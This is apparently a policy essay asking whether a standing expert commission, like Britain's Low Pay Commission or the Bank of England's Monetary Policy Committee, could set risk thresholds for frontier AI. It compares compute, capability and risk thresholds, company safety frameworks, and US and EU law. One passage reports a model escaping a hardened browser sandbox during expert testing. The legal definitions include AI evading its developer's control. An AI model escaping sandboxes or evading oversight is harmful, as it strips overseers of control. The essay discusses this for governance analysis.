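# Could an expert commission set risk thresholds for frontier AI? Lessons from the Low Pay Commission and monetary policy committees

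## AI risk thresholds and the commissions that governments follow

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A threshold for these models is a point, set in advance, beyond which the developer has to do more, such as run further tests, add safeguards or perhaps hold back the release. AI companies have set most of these thresholds for their own products, and legislators in the European Union, California and New York have added a few since 2024.

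Governments need contested numbers in many other fields, and in some of them ministers have given the work to an expert commission, a standing body outside a ministry that recommends or sets a number used in policy. Two well-known examples are Britain's Low Pay Commission (LPC), which recommends the minimum wage, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets the country's policy interest rate. British governments usually defer to both, accepting their numbers despite having legal means to refuse or change them. Whether a commission could win the same deference for AI thresholds depends partly on what kind of threshold it would produce.

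### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit stated as the amount of computation used to train a model. The best-known one is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten million billion billion arithmetic steps. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model stays legal, but according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents to the Commission and guard the model against theft and misuse. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models,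 block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Developers can calculate the number of operations a model will need before training begins, which makes the count attractive as a threshold. But it is a poor guide to danger, and it gets poorer as better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass a threshold based on the technology of 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission, which has the power to change the figure, had not committed to one. The figure was still 10^25 in the July text. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, called thresholds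 "imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to plan for changing what the threshold measures as well as its value.

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety rulebook, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

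OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first model that the company placed at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment where web pages run, and executed commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and added monitors that can stop it mid-task. It also planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI concluded that these safeguards were good enough for release. The Critical threshold contains no numbers, so somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as hardened.

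A risk threshold is a limit expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, offers a template in which an AI system must not add more than Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of size X. As an invented example, let X be one billion dollars and Y be 0.1 points a year. The developer would have to estimate the yearly chance of such an attack with and without the model, then subtract one from the other. If the chance without the model is 2 per cent, the chance with it may not exceed 2.1 per cent. Nobody has a long enough record of billion-dollar AI-assisted attacks to tell 2 per cent from 3, so the error in either estimate would be much larger than the permitted increase.

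The GovAI paper argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. It also argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit on risk, which is quite different from current practice.

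Ministers could ask an expert commission for any of these limits. A commission would matter most for capability and risk thresholds, because these define when a system is too dangerous without further safeguards. A compute threshold mostly identifies which models need a closer look.

### Who draws the lines now

Companies write the capability thresholds and revise them often. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and issued four versions between February and May 2026. Two changed the wording of a threshold, one by clarifying what it would mean for AI to double the pace of AI progress and the other by revising the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic admitted that it had become harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more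 subjective than we would like". In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

A company should revise its rules when it learns something new about its models. But the same company writes the threshold, tests the model against it, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and profits from the release. This arrangement would be unusual in most other dangerous industries.

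American state law leaves it largely in place. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

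They also share a definition of catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, defines it as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over one billion dollars in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The New York State Senate text repeats this definition and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

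This definition is about half of a risk threshold. It gives a figure for severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", which a lawyer could argue covers a chance of one in a hundred or of one in ten thousand. Neither law forbids the release of a model that poses such a risk. Instead, a large developer must address the risk in a published safety framework, where it defines its own capability thresholds. In New York, failing to follow that framework is a violation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The laws resemble the companies' own frameworks, which, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

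One provision of SB 53 creates a task fairly similar to the LPC's. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature does not have to follow the advice. But the department is part of the government rather than an outside body, and it advises only on who the law should cover. The law does not require it to reconsider the 50-casualty threshold or to say what probability of that many casualties would be too high.

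### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

The main attempt at common thresholds dates from the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models were to them. Each company was to explain how it had chosen its thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no mitigation could keep the risk below a threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at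 all. Each company was to publish a framework covering these points before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

All of this was voluntary, and a company could state its thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk, or in terms of safeguards and the setting of use. Home governments were to have "input", as appropriate, but the companies would set the thresholds themselves, as if employers set the minimum wage after hearing from the minister.

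The next day, 27 nations and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and to aim for proposals in time for the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They said AI could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. China joined the discussions but did not sign.

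No common set of thresholds has followed. Four months after the French summit, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a survey by an industry body, found that thresholds still varied between companies' frameworks. In October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was still pledging to seek an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

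### Two British bodies and their numbers

The Low Pay Commission dates from 1997. Labour won that year's election promising to introduce a national minimum wage, and its manifesto said that the level would depend on economic circumstances and the advice of an independent commission, not a rigid formula. According to the UK government's *Roles and responsibilities*, the commission began without a statutory basis, to recommend how to introduce the wage; the National Minimum Wage Act 1998 then put it into law, and in June 2001 the government announced that its monitoring role would be permanent. The wage took effect on 1 April 1999, according to the Low Pay Commission's *20 years of the National Minimum Wage* (2019). The report calls the commission's way of working "social partnership", in which employers, workers and independent experts sit together and have to agree on a number.

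The Low Pay Commission recommends hourly rates in pounds and pence, with a main rate for adults and lower ones for younger workers. The business secretary can reject some or all of these recommendations, but must then explain why in Parliament. The commission's *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* records that it submitted its recommendations for the April 2026 rates on 27 October 2025 and that the government announced its acceptance on 26 November. Its *LPC recommendations take the National Living Wage to £12.71* adds that ministers accepted them in full. The commission has since recommended a main rate of £13.21 from April 2027.

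The Monetary Policy Committee also dates from 1997. On 6 May, five days after the general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates, which chancellors had done until then. The change was meant to make the commitment to low inflation credible. A politician who controls interest rates has a motive to cut them before an election, and lenders and wage bargainers who expect this will build higher inflation into their contracts. The committee sets Bank Rate, the interest that the Bank pays commercial banks on the money they hold with it, which affects the rates on mortgages and business loans. Its decisions take effect without a minister's approval. The Bank of England Act 1998 leaves the Treasury to define the inflation target, which is 2 per cent. It also lets the Treasury direct the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and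 "extreme economic circumstances" require it. No chancellor used that power in the committee's first twenty-five years.

Ministers defer to the LPC by acting on its recommended rate each year, and the rate has no effect on employers until they do. They defer to the MPC by not using their reserve power and not changing the Act. An AI body could follow either pattern, sending its thresholds to a minister as advice or binding developers directly. Formal power can't fully explain deference, since the LPC has very little of it.

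A government might follow a commission because its numbers are sound or because it is convenient to have somebody else to blame, so deference doesn't prove that the commission is any good. Following it by habit would be justified only if its thresholds were better than those that ministers or companies would have chosen without it, and if its mistakes came to light early enough to correct. For frontier AI, the question of what would lead governments to adopt a commission's thresholds by habit is therefore separate from the question of whether that habit would be justified.

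## What politicians decide and what they leave to the commission

Both British commissions work to a remit, in which politicians set out in writing the goal and the factors to weigh. A commission with goal independence chooses its own aim, while one with instrument independence chooses only how to meet an aim set by others. Since 1997 the MPC has had instrument independence but never goal independence. The LPC's freedom has changed several times. Until 2015 ministers gave it a broad aim and let it decide what minimum wage would meet it. Then they gave it a target, and since March 2026 they have asked it to treat that target as a reference point.

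### The inflation target and the open letter

Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank's monetary policy objectives are to maintain price stability and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Act also removed monetary policy from the Treasury's general power, dating from 1946, to direct the Bank. The Treasury must define price stability at least once every twelve months, and the chancellor does so in a letter to the Bank's governor (HM Treasury, *Monetary policy remit*, 2025).

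The chancellor set the inflation target at 2 per cent a year on the Consumer Prices Index in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024). The target is symmetric, so inflation of 1 per cent is as much of a miss as 3 per cent. It applies at all times, but the committee may let inflation stay off target for a while and decides how long. If a jump in energy prices pushes inflation up, for example, forcing it straight back down could require interest rates high enough to cause large losses of output and jobs.

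In exchange, the governor must send the chancellor an open letter whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target. The letter explains why inflation has moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long the return to 2 per cent should take, and how the committee has traded off inflation against output. If inflation is still outside the margin three months later, the governor writes again. The chancellor's reply confirms whether the committee has struck an appropriate balance. The remit sets no penalty for missing the target.

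These letters have been fairly common lately. Bailey (2025), the governor, wrote in September 2025 about inflation of 3.8 per cent, and again in December, when it was 3.2 per cent. In April 2026 the Bank of England (2026) had to explain inflation of 3.3 per cent. In the reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), the chancellor acknowledged a forecast that inflation would still be 3.3 per cent in the third quarter because the Iran war had raised energy costs. In June, according to City AM's *Bank of England to 'tolerate slow return' to inflation target*, Bailey voted to hold interest rates and was prepared to accept above-target inflation in the medium term. Although the chancellor set the 2 per cent target, the committee decided how long households would face inflation above it.

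The Treasury's reserve power to take over monetary policy has tight limits. The Act's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) requires the Treasury to consult the governor before making an order. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. While it is in force, the Bank's two statutory objectives have no effect, so the chancellor takes the blame for inflation.

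A government could copy most of this for AI, but the timing would need to change. Parliament votes on the Treasury's order after it has taken effect. This is tolerable because the MPC can raise rates again once the order ends. But if a minister suspended an AI threshold for even a month, a company could publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make it run), and nobody could recall the copies. Parliament would therefore have to approve any loosening in advance, though it could probably let a minister tighten a threshold first and vote later.

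### The Low Pay Commission's changing instructions

Labour's 1992 manifesto proposed setting the minimum wage by formula, at half of male median earnings, rising over time to two-thirds. Rutter's *Putting low pay out of commission* describes the pledge as an electoral liability. By 1997 the party was promising a commission instead of a figure.

The new commission had to decide for itself much of what the minimum wage was for. In its first report, quoted in the Low Pay Commission's *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026), it said that a minimum wage should deal with the worst exploitation, give people a real incentive to work and make pay more equal, but should not be so high that it put low-paid workers' jobs at risk. The government's 2014 remit was almost as open, calling for rates that helped as many low-paid workers as possible without damaging their employment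 prospects. Nobody told the commission how many lost jobs would count as damage, so it came close to having goal independence. It used that freedom cautiously. The bite, meaning the minimum wage as a share of median hourly pay, rose from 45.6 per cent in 1999 to 52.5 per cent in 2015.

George Osborne, the Conservative chancellor, ended this arrangement in the Budget of July 2015. He announced a National Living Wage for workers aged 25 and over, starting at £7.20 in April 2016 and expected to reach £9 by 2020. The commission would recommend the steps in between, so that the rate reached 60 per cent of median earnings in 2020. According to Rutter, the government had not consulted the commission beforehand, and Osborne instead quoted the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, on the effect on jobs. Labour had been no more careful in opposition, having just fought an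 election on a promise of £8 an hour without mentioning the commission it had created.

Rutter argued that, with the start and end points fixed, the commission had much less to advise on, and a later chancellor might decide to do without it. The commission survived, but Rutter was right about its scope. In its 2026 paper, the Low Pay Commission explained that it could go slower or faster in the early years of a target and catch up later, but that it lost this freedom as the deadline approached.

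Osborne had also decided roughly how much unemployment the government would accept in return for higher pay, which the old remit had left open. The OBR expected the new wage to raise unemployment by about 60,000 by 2020, with a range of 20,000 to 110,000, and the government went ahead. Other instructions were still vague. Ministers made the target "subject to sustained economic growth" and left the commission to decide when that condition was met. The Low Pay Commission's *The National Living Wage Beyond 2020* (2019) records that the commission took it to mean growth of 1 per cent a year.

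In March 2020 the government set a new target of two-thirds of median earnings by 2024. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts pay below two-thirds of the median as low, so ministers could present the target as an end to low pay. This time they added an "emergency brake", which let the commission recommend a review of the target or its deadline if the economic evidence justified one. They also accepted the commission's advice to lower the starting age for the full rate to 23 in 2021 and 21 in 2024. Younger workers earn less, so including them lowered both the median and the hourly rate needed to reach two-thirds of it.

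Judged by pay, the targets worked. The adult rate has risen by an average of 2.9 per cent in real terms at each increase since the National Living Wage began, compared with 1.9 per cent before. The commission has found no strong evidence of substantial job losses, and it thinks the minimum wage would probably be lower today without the targets. It says a body that relies on evidence finds it hard to argue for an ambitious rate before anyone has seen the effects of one, so a government that wants a more ambitious rate has to push for it and accept some risk.

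An AI commission would have this problem in reverse. It would struggle to justify strict safeguards against a type of attack that had never happened, and it could not reasonably let an attack happen to measure the effects. Its remit would need to specify how cautious to be when evidence is limited.

### How a change in statistics raised the minimum wage

A less obvious weakness of the two-thirds target was that a change in how pay was measured could change the minimum wage. The commission measures median pay with an annual survey by the Office for National Statistics. In 2024 the statisticians introduced a new method that brought more high earners into the sample, and measured pay came out higher than expected. Cominetti (2026) explains in *It's good to be flexible*, a commentary for the Resolution Foundation think tank, that the remit left the commission little choice but to pass this on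 to the rate for April 2025. The minimum wage therefore rose by more than anyone had intended, in the same month that employers' National Insurance contributions went up.

The same thing could happen to a capability threshold if a legislature tied it to a score on a particular test. Whenever the test's designers replaced questions or marked the answers differently, the limit on dangerous models would move too. Politicians can avoid this by defining the danger in words in the remit and letting the commission choose how to measure it.

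The government's next instructions still set a firm floor. The UK Government's *Low Pay Commission Remit 2025* (2025) asked for a rate that "does not drop below" two-thirds of median earnings. It also asked the commission to minimise the effect on employment, but set no numerical limit on that effect. Ministers published the remit in August, after the commission had done most of that year's consultation. The resulting rate for April 2026, £12.71, met the floor.

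In March 2026 ministers loosened the wording. The UK Government's *Low Pay Commission Remit 2026* (2026) made two-thirds the "key reference point" and listed four factors to consider, without ranking or weighting them: the labour market, the cost of living, the impact on businesses and competitiveness, and wider economic conditions. Ministers also left the commission entirely free to decide how quickly to bring the rate for 18- to 20-year-olds up to the adult rate. In *Letter from Peter Kyle to Low Pay Commission Remit 2026*, Kyle (2026) wrote as business secretary that this responded to the commission's concerns about jobs for young people. The commission therefore had some influence over its instructions, although ministers still issued them.

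### The £13.21 decision

The rates for April 2027 were the first under the new wording. In the spring, the Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026) projected that two-thirds of median earnings would be about £13.18 an hour in October 2027 (range £13.02 to £13.34), which would have meant raising the rate by 3.7 per cent. The new pay survey then showed that median hourly pay had grown by 5.9 per cent in the year to April 2026, and the commission raised its estimate to £13.44, which meant raising the rate by 5.7 per cent.

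The commission recommended a 3.9 per cent rise to £13.21 an hour, rather than £13.44, and ministers agreed. If £13.44 is two-thirds of the projected median, the median is £20.16 and £13.21 is about 65.5 per cent of it. The 23p difference is worth about £480 a year to somebody working 40 hours a week. Under the 2025 wording, the commission would have found it very hard to recommend £13.21.

EconoTimes' *UK National Living Wage to Rise 3.9% to £13.21, Below LPC Benchmark* (2026) reports the commission's reasons for caution. Demand for workers was weak, the commission expected unemployment to rise, and vacancies were at their lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic. The commission was cautious even though it had found no robust evidence that recent increases in the adult rate had reduced employment. The increase was still above the range of inflation forecasts, so the new rate should keep its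 value.

The commission was even more cautious about younger workers. Cominetti estimated that equalising rates by 2029 would have meant a rise of roughly 10 per cent for 18- to 20-year-olds. The commission gave them the same 3.9 per cent rise as older workers, pausing convergence in 2027 even though the government still wants one rate for all adults. Cominetti agreed with the pause because nobody could be sure whether the minimum wage was to blame for the poor youth labour market. The case for the pause was therefore as much about who should bear the risk of a mistake as about the data.

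Ministers had meanwhile offered the commission a say in choosing the target. In the 2025 remit, they asked it to publish the criteria that would have to be met before the target could go above two-thirds. The commission modelled many scenarios for jobs and prices and estimated the harm each option might do, but it declined to name levels of growth or employment at which a higher target would be safe. It doubted that such levels could be found. The OBR's 2015 employment forecast had helped to justify the first target, but employment then grew by far more than the OBR expected, and the target may have succeeded only because of that luck. The commission wrote that whether to have a higher target was a political choice, which depended mainly on the government's "risk appetite for job losses". It had said much the same about the two-thirds target in 2019.

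An AI commission could answer a similar request in the same way, leaving ministers to choose the limit. It could tell them which models would probably need more safeguards under a strict or a loose limit, how long those safeguards might delay a release, and how much risk would remain.

### Tucker's tests for delegation

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, discusses what elected politicians may properly hand to officials whom voters cannot remove. He argues that good results alone can't justify an independent body, since every body has bad years and the public must still accept its authority in them. He thinks the legislature should delegate only if it can state a clear goal and check progress towards it. The public's preferences about the goal should be reasonably settled, the tools should be likely to work, and there should be grounds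 to think that politicians would stray from the goal if they kept control. The legislature should make big choices about values, or about who gains and who loses, itself rather than leave them to the body. Legislators also need to understand the arrangement well enough to explain it to voters and to ask its officials sensible questions.

Tucker was thinking of bodies like the MPC, whose decisions take effect without a minister's approval. A minister can reject an advisory commission's number, but if ministers accept it every year, the practical difference is small and the tests are worth applying to both kinds of body.

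Checking progress would be the hardest part for an AI commission. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, and anybody can compare it with the 2 per cent target. Suppose Parliament decided that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack killing more than 50 people must not exceed one in 10,000. If the true chance were one in 1,000, ten times the limit, the country would still have a 90 per cent chance of going a century without such an attack. Parliament could therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without one about whether the commission was doing its job.

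Bank regulators have a similar difficulty, since financial crises are rare. In this respect, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which exists to preserve financial stability, is a closer model for AI than the MPC. It also receives its own annual letter from the chancellor, most recently the UK Government's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025). For banks, Tucker recommends a standard of resilience that outsiders can monitor. A rule might require each bank to hold capital equal to at least a set share of its assets, which supervisors can check without waiting for a crash. The AI version would be a capability threshold with a list of required safeguards. Parliament could find out whether developers had tested for the capability and whether the safeguards withstood attack, but it would still have to take the commission's word that meeting the standard kept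 the risk below one in 10,000.

Public preferences are only partly settled. The Californian and New York laws and the Seoul statement show some agreement on which harms are severe, but none on what probability of those harms is acceptable. A commission given the current Californian definition as its remit would have to decide what probability made a risk "material", which is the sort of value choice that Tucker wants legislators to make.

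A minister courting investment from an AI company has a reason to relax a threshold just before a big release, and independence could guard against that. It is harder to say whether the tools would work. Interest rates affect inflation slowly and unpredictably, but central banks have decades of experience with them. AI developers have only a few years of experience with their safeguards, and each new model may be better at getting around them.

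Decisions about AI releases also create winners and losers. If a commission let only a few testers use a model for cybersecurity work, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra, it would be choosing which banks, hospitals and software firms could use the best tool to find flaws in their own systems and which had to wait. Legislators could settle part of this in advance, for example by giving priority to operators of essential services.

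Tucker's demand that legislators understand the scheme is the clearest guide to dividing the work. Most formulas for setting interest rates depend on the equilibrium real interest rate, which Tucker doubts many legislators could explain. But they could explain why low and stable inflation is good. Similarly, a member of Parliament could defend a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of an attack that kills 50 people, and voters could call it too lax or too strict. Few members could defend a particular score on a virology test or say which computer systems count as hardened.

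So the legislature should state how much harm is tolerable, and the commission should work out which capabilities would cause more than that. The GovAI paper on risk thresholds proposes that regulators, rather than the legislature, decide how much harm is tolerable. The EU's AI Act mostly does the reverse of what Tucker's approach implies. It sets a technical threshold of 10^25 operations but no limit on risk, much as if Parliament had written Bank Rate into an act and left out the inflation target. Without a stated limit on risk, it is hard to say what the technical threshold should be.

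### Value judgements inside technical ones

The main objection to this division is that nobody can keep the two sides apart. Both British commissions provide evidence for this, because they make trade-offs that economics can inform but can't settle. When the MPC takes longer to return inflation to 2 per cent, it saves some people's jobs, but everyone pays higher prices in the meantime. When the LPC chose £13.21, it gave up about £480 a year for a full-time worker on the minimum wage to protect against job losses that it had not been able to find in the data.

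The problem would be worse for AI because the estimates are so uncertain. If Parliament set a limit of 0.1 percentage points on how much a model may add to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, a commission's experts might give a central estimate of 0.08 points and think the true figure could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.5. The model would pass if the commission went by the central estimate and fail if it went by the top of the range. By choosing how to handle that uncertainty, the commission would decide whether the company could release the model without more safeguards, even though Parliament had set the limit.

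The choice of comparison matters as much. The commission could compare the world with the new model to a world with no such models, or to today's world, where last month's models are already on sale. Under the second method, ten releases in a row could each add 0.09 points and pass, but together they would add 0.9 points, nine times the limit. The choice could easily have more effect than the limit itself, even though it looks like a detail of method that a legislature would happily leave to experts.

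Politicians also have a motive to avoid saying how much harm is acceptable. A target of 2 per cent inflation offends hardly anyone, but a minister would find it very hard to defend "we accept a one in 10,000 chance each year that 50 people die" on television. In 2015 Osborne didn't name an acceptable number of lost jobs, and only quoted the OBR's description of the effect as "fractional". If ministers write a vague AI remit to avoid such statements, the commission will have goal independence even if nobody intended it.

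The best reply to these objections is that the division can be useful without being perfect. In the MPC's remit, the chancellor acknowledges that the committee makes trade-offs and requires it to state them. The remit also gives an elected politician a regular occasion to object. Ministers rewrote the LPC's remit after the statistical accident of 2025, and the commission's next decision was quite different. In both cases unelected people made value judgements, but others could see those judgements and change the instructions.

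For AI, legislators could also use the remit to settle some of the value judgements they can foresee. They could tell the commission to use a cautious estimate instead of the central one, to count the combined effect of all models on the market, and to say whether it had set any benefits against the risk. The commission would make the remaining judgements itself and publish them alongside its thresholds. For each judgement, it would also publish the result that a different reasonable choice would have produced. A minister would have to reply in public, as the chancellor does to the governor.

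## Who sits on the commission and how members reach agreement

The members decide whatever the remit leaves open, so it matters who they are and how they settle disagreements. Both British bodies have nine members. The LPC has three from trade unions, three from employers, two independent experts and a chair, and they look for a number that all of them can accept. The MPC is made up of experts, five from inside the Bank of England and four from outside, who decide by majority and publish how each of them voted.

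### Unions and employers on the Low Pay Commission

William Brown, who joined the Low Pay Commission in 1997 as one of its two independents, describes its first members in *The Operation of the Low Pay Commission*. The union members were the head of a clothing union, the chief economist of the Trades Union Congress (TUC, the federation of British unions), and an executive member of the union UNISON. The employer members were a human resources director from a hotel and catering group, a policy director from the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), and the head of a retailers' federation. The chair, George Bain, was an academic with long experience as an arbitrator.

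The government advertised the posts openly and consulted the TUC and CBI about whom to appoint. Members then served as individuals, and neither organisation could instruct them, but they still faced pressure from their colleagues. For example, most large unions had conference policies against any lower rate for young workers, so a commissioner from a union who accepted one could expect strong criticism.

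Hardly any of the people with most at stake had a direct representative on the Low Pay Commission. Low-paid workers rarely belonged to unions, and most union members already earned more than the minimum wage. The large employers on the commission also tended to pay well above it, so a higher rate would mainly have hurt their lower-paying rivals. Brown (2009), in *The Process of Fixing the British National Minimum Wage, 1997-2007*, still found that the commissioners from unions always pushed for a higher rate, and attributed this to the unions' egalitarian ethos. The employers restrained them, but also wanted the minimum wage to cover as many workers as possible without causing job losses.

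### How the members negotiate a minimum wage

Brown based his 2009 paper on a diary he kept during his ten years as a commissioner. He was not a neutral observer, but notes made at the time are better evidence than later recollections.

Work on a new rate began months in advance, when members suggested topics for the staff to research. They discussed the results at one retreat and chose the rate at another two months later, which lasted at least two days and took place in a small country hotel. The second retreat opened with a briefing on the latest economic data. The chair usually asked the independents to bid first and justify their figures, so that the discussion started from the evidence. The union members then bid above the eventual rate and the employers below it, though members on the same side often disagreed. The chair adjourned the meeting, talked to members individually or one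 side at a time, and suggested compromises. Everybody then met again for another round of bids, and they repeated this process until they agreed.

Brown gives these figures for the five main negotiations:

| Year | Hours of meetings | Rounds of bids | Gap between highest and lowest opening bids (% of agreed rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 2001 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| 2003 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
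| 2005 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 2007 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The gap between members' positions in 1998 was worth about 36p on an agreed rate of £3.60. Practice didn't make agreement any easier. In 2007 the members started closer together than ever but still needed 14 hours, partly because earlier forecasts of pay growth had turned out too high and the side that had benefited was reluctant to give anything back.

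Some of the chairs' suggestions broke deadlocks by giving members more to trade, such as splitting an increase into two stages, attaching a statement about future increases, or no longer insisting on multiples of 5p. When that failed, the independents could apply more pressure. Together with the chair they had three votes, so whichever side they joined would win by six to three. Twice, with the chair's agreement, the independents warned one side that they would back the other unless it moved. On another occasion the three of them threatened to write a minority report.

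The LPC's unanimity depended partly on the threat of a majority vote. The losing side would have had to write its own minority report, which ministers would probably have rejected, so each side had good reason to compromise. Brown compares the process to final-offer arbitration, in which an arbitrator has to pick one side's offer unchanged, so neither side gains by making an extreme one.

According to the Low Pay Commission, its members agreed unanimously every year from 1998 up to its report of April 2026. They valued unanimity because they thought a split would force the government to choose the rate itself, which would damage the minimum wage. Germany's minimum wage commission, by contrast, outvoted its union members in 2023. The Low Pay Commission's *LPC advice to Government on 2026 minimum wage rates* (2025) thanks ministers for filling a vacant worker's seat and notes that the commission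 had last had all its members in October 2022. A minister can therefore weaken one side in the negotiations by being slow to appoint a member.

Most of the commission's work involved much less conflict. In its first ten years, only three issues divided members by background: the level of the main rate, whether young workers should have a lower rate at all, and, briefly, the treatment of statutory bank holidays. Members also disagreed about tips, agency workers, apprentices, homeworkers and employer-provided accommodation, but an outsider would have struggled to tell from their arguments who came from a union and who came from business. Several members changed their minds about accommodation more than once as new evidence came in.

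Unions and employers' groups had taken public positions on the main rate and the youth rate, which made it harder for members to compromise. Research helped, because a member could cite a new finding as the reason for changing position. The commission eventually agreed on a lower youth rate in this way, and members then did not split over its level.

Members of an AI commission would probably agree fairly easily on how many attempts a model should get at a test. They would find it much harder to agree on how strict a threshold should be, because companies and campaigners already have public positions on that.

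### Majority voting on the Monetary Policy Committee

The five internal members of the MPC are the governor, three deputy governors and the Bank's chief economist. The chancellor appoints the four external members, who serve three-year terms. None of the nine represents borrowers, savers, banks or unions. Each has one vote, and the governor has a casting vote in a tie.

These votes can change the outcome. In August 2005 the committee cut interest rates by five votes to four against the wishes of the governor, Mervyn King. In August 2025 it split three ways, with four members favouring no change, four a cut of a quarter of a point and one, Alan Taylor, a cut of half a point. The committee had to vote a second time, for the first time in its history, and Taylor switched to the smaller cut, which then passed by five votes to four. The losing four included a deputy governor and the chief economist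 as well as two external members, so the Bank's own officials don't always vote together.

Published votes also give outsiders some idea of what may come next. Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, reports that support for a rise went from three of the nine members at one meeting to eight at the next, in November 2026. Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026) adds that the ninth member wanted a bigger rise, to 4.25 per cent. Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026), a note for investors, identifies her as Catherine Mann, an external member. Danske Bank had expected the rise but not such a lopsided vote, and found that members' individual statements differed about where rates should go next.

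Under the LPC's method, outsiders do not learn how far apart members were at the start. In 2003 ministers received a single agreed recommendation from members whose opening bids had been 14 per cent apart. For an AI threshold, knowing about such a gap could be as useful as the threshold itself. A minister who learned that four of nine experts thought a threshold far too loose might fund more research or bring the next review forward.

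*Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC* (Petra Gerlach-Kristen, 2009) found that external members voted against the majority more often than internal members did, and that they typically wanted lower interest rates. They may have been less attached to the Bank's forecasts, which would be a good reason to have outsiders on an AI commission. But they may simply have disliked recessions more, which would suggest that choosing the outsiders also means choosing how cautious the commission will be.

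### What experiments on group decisions found

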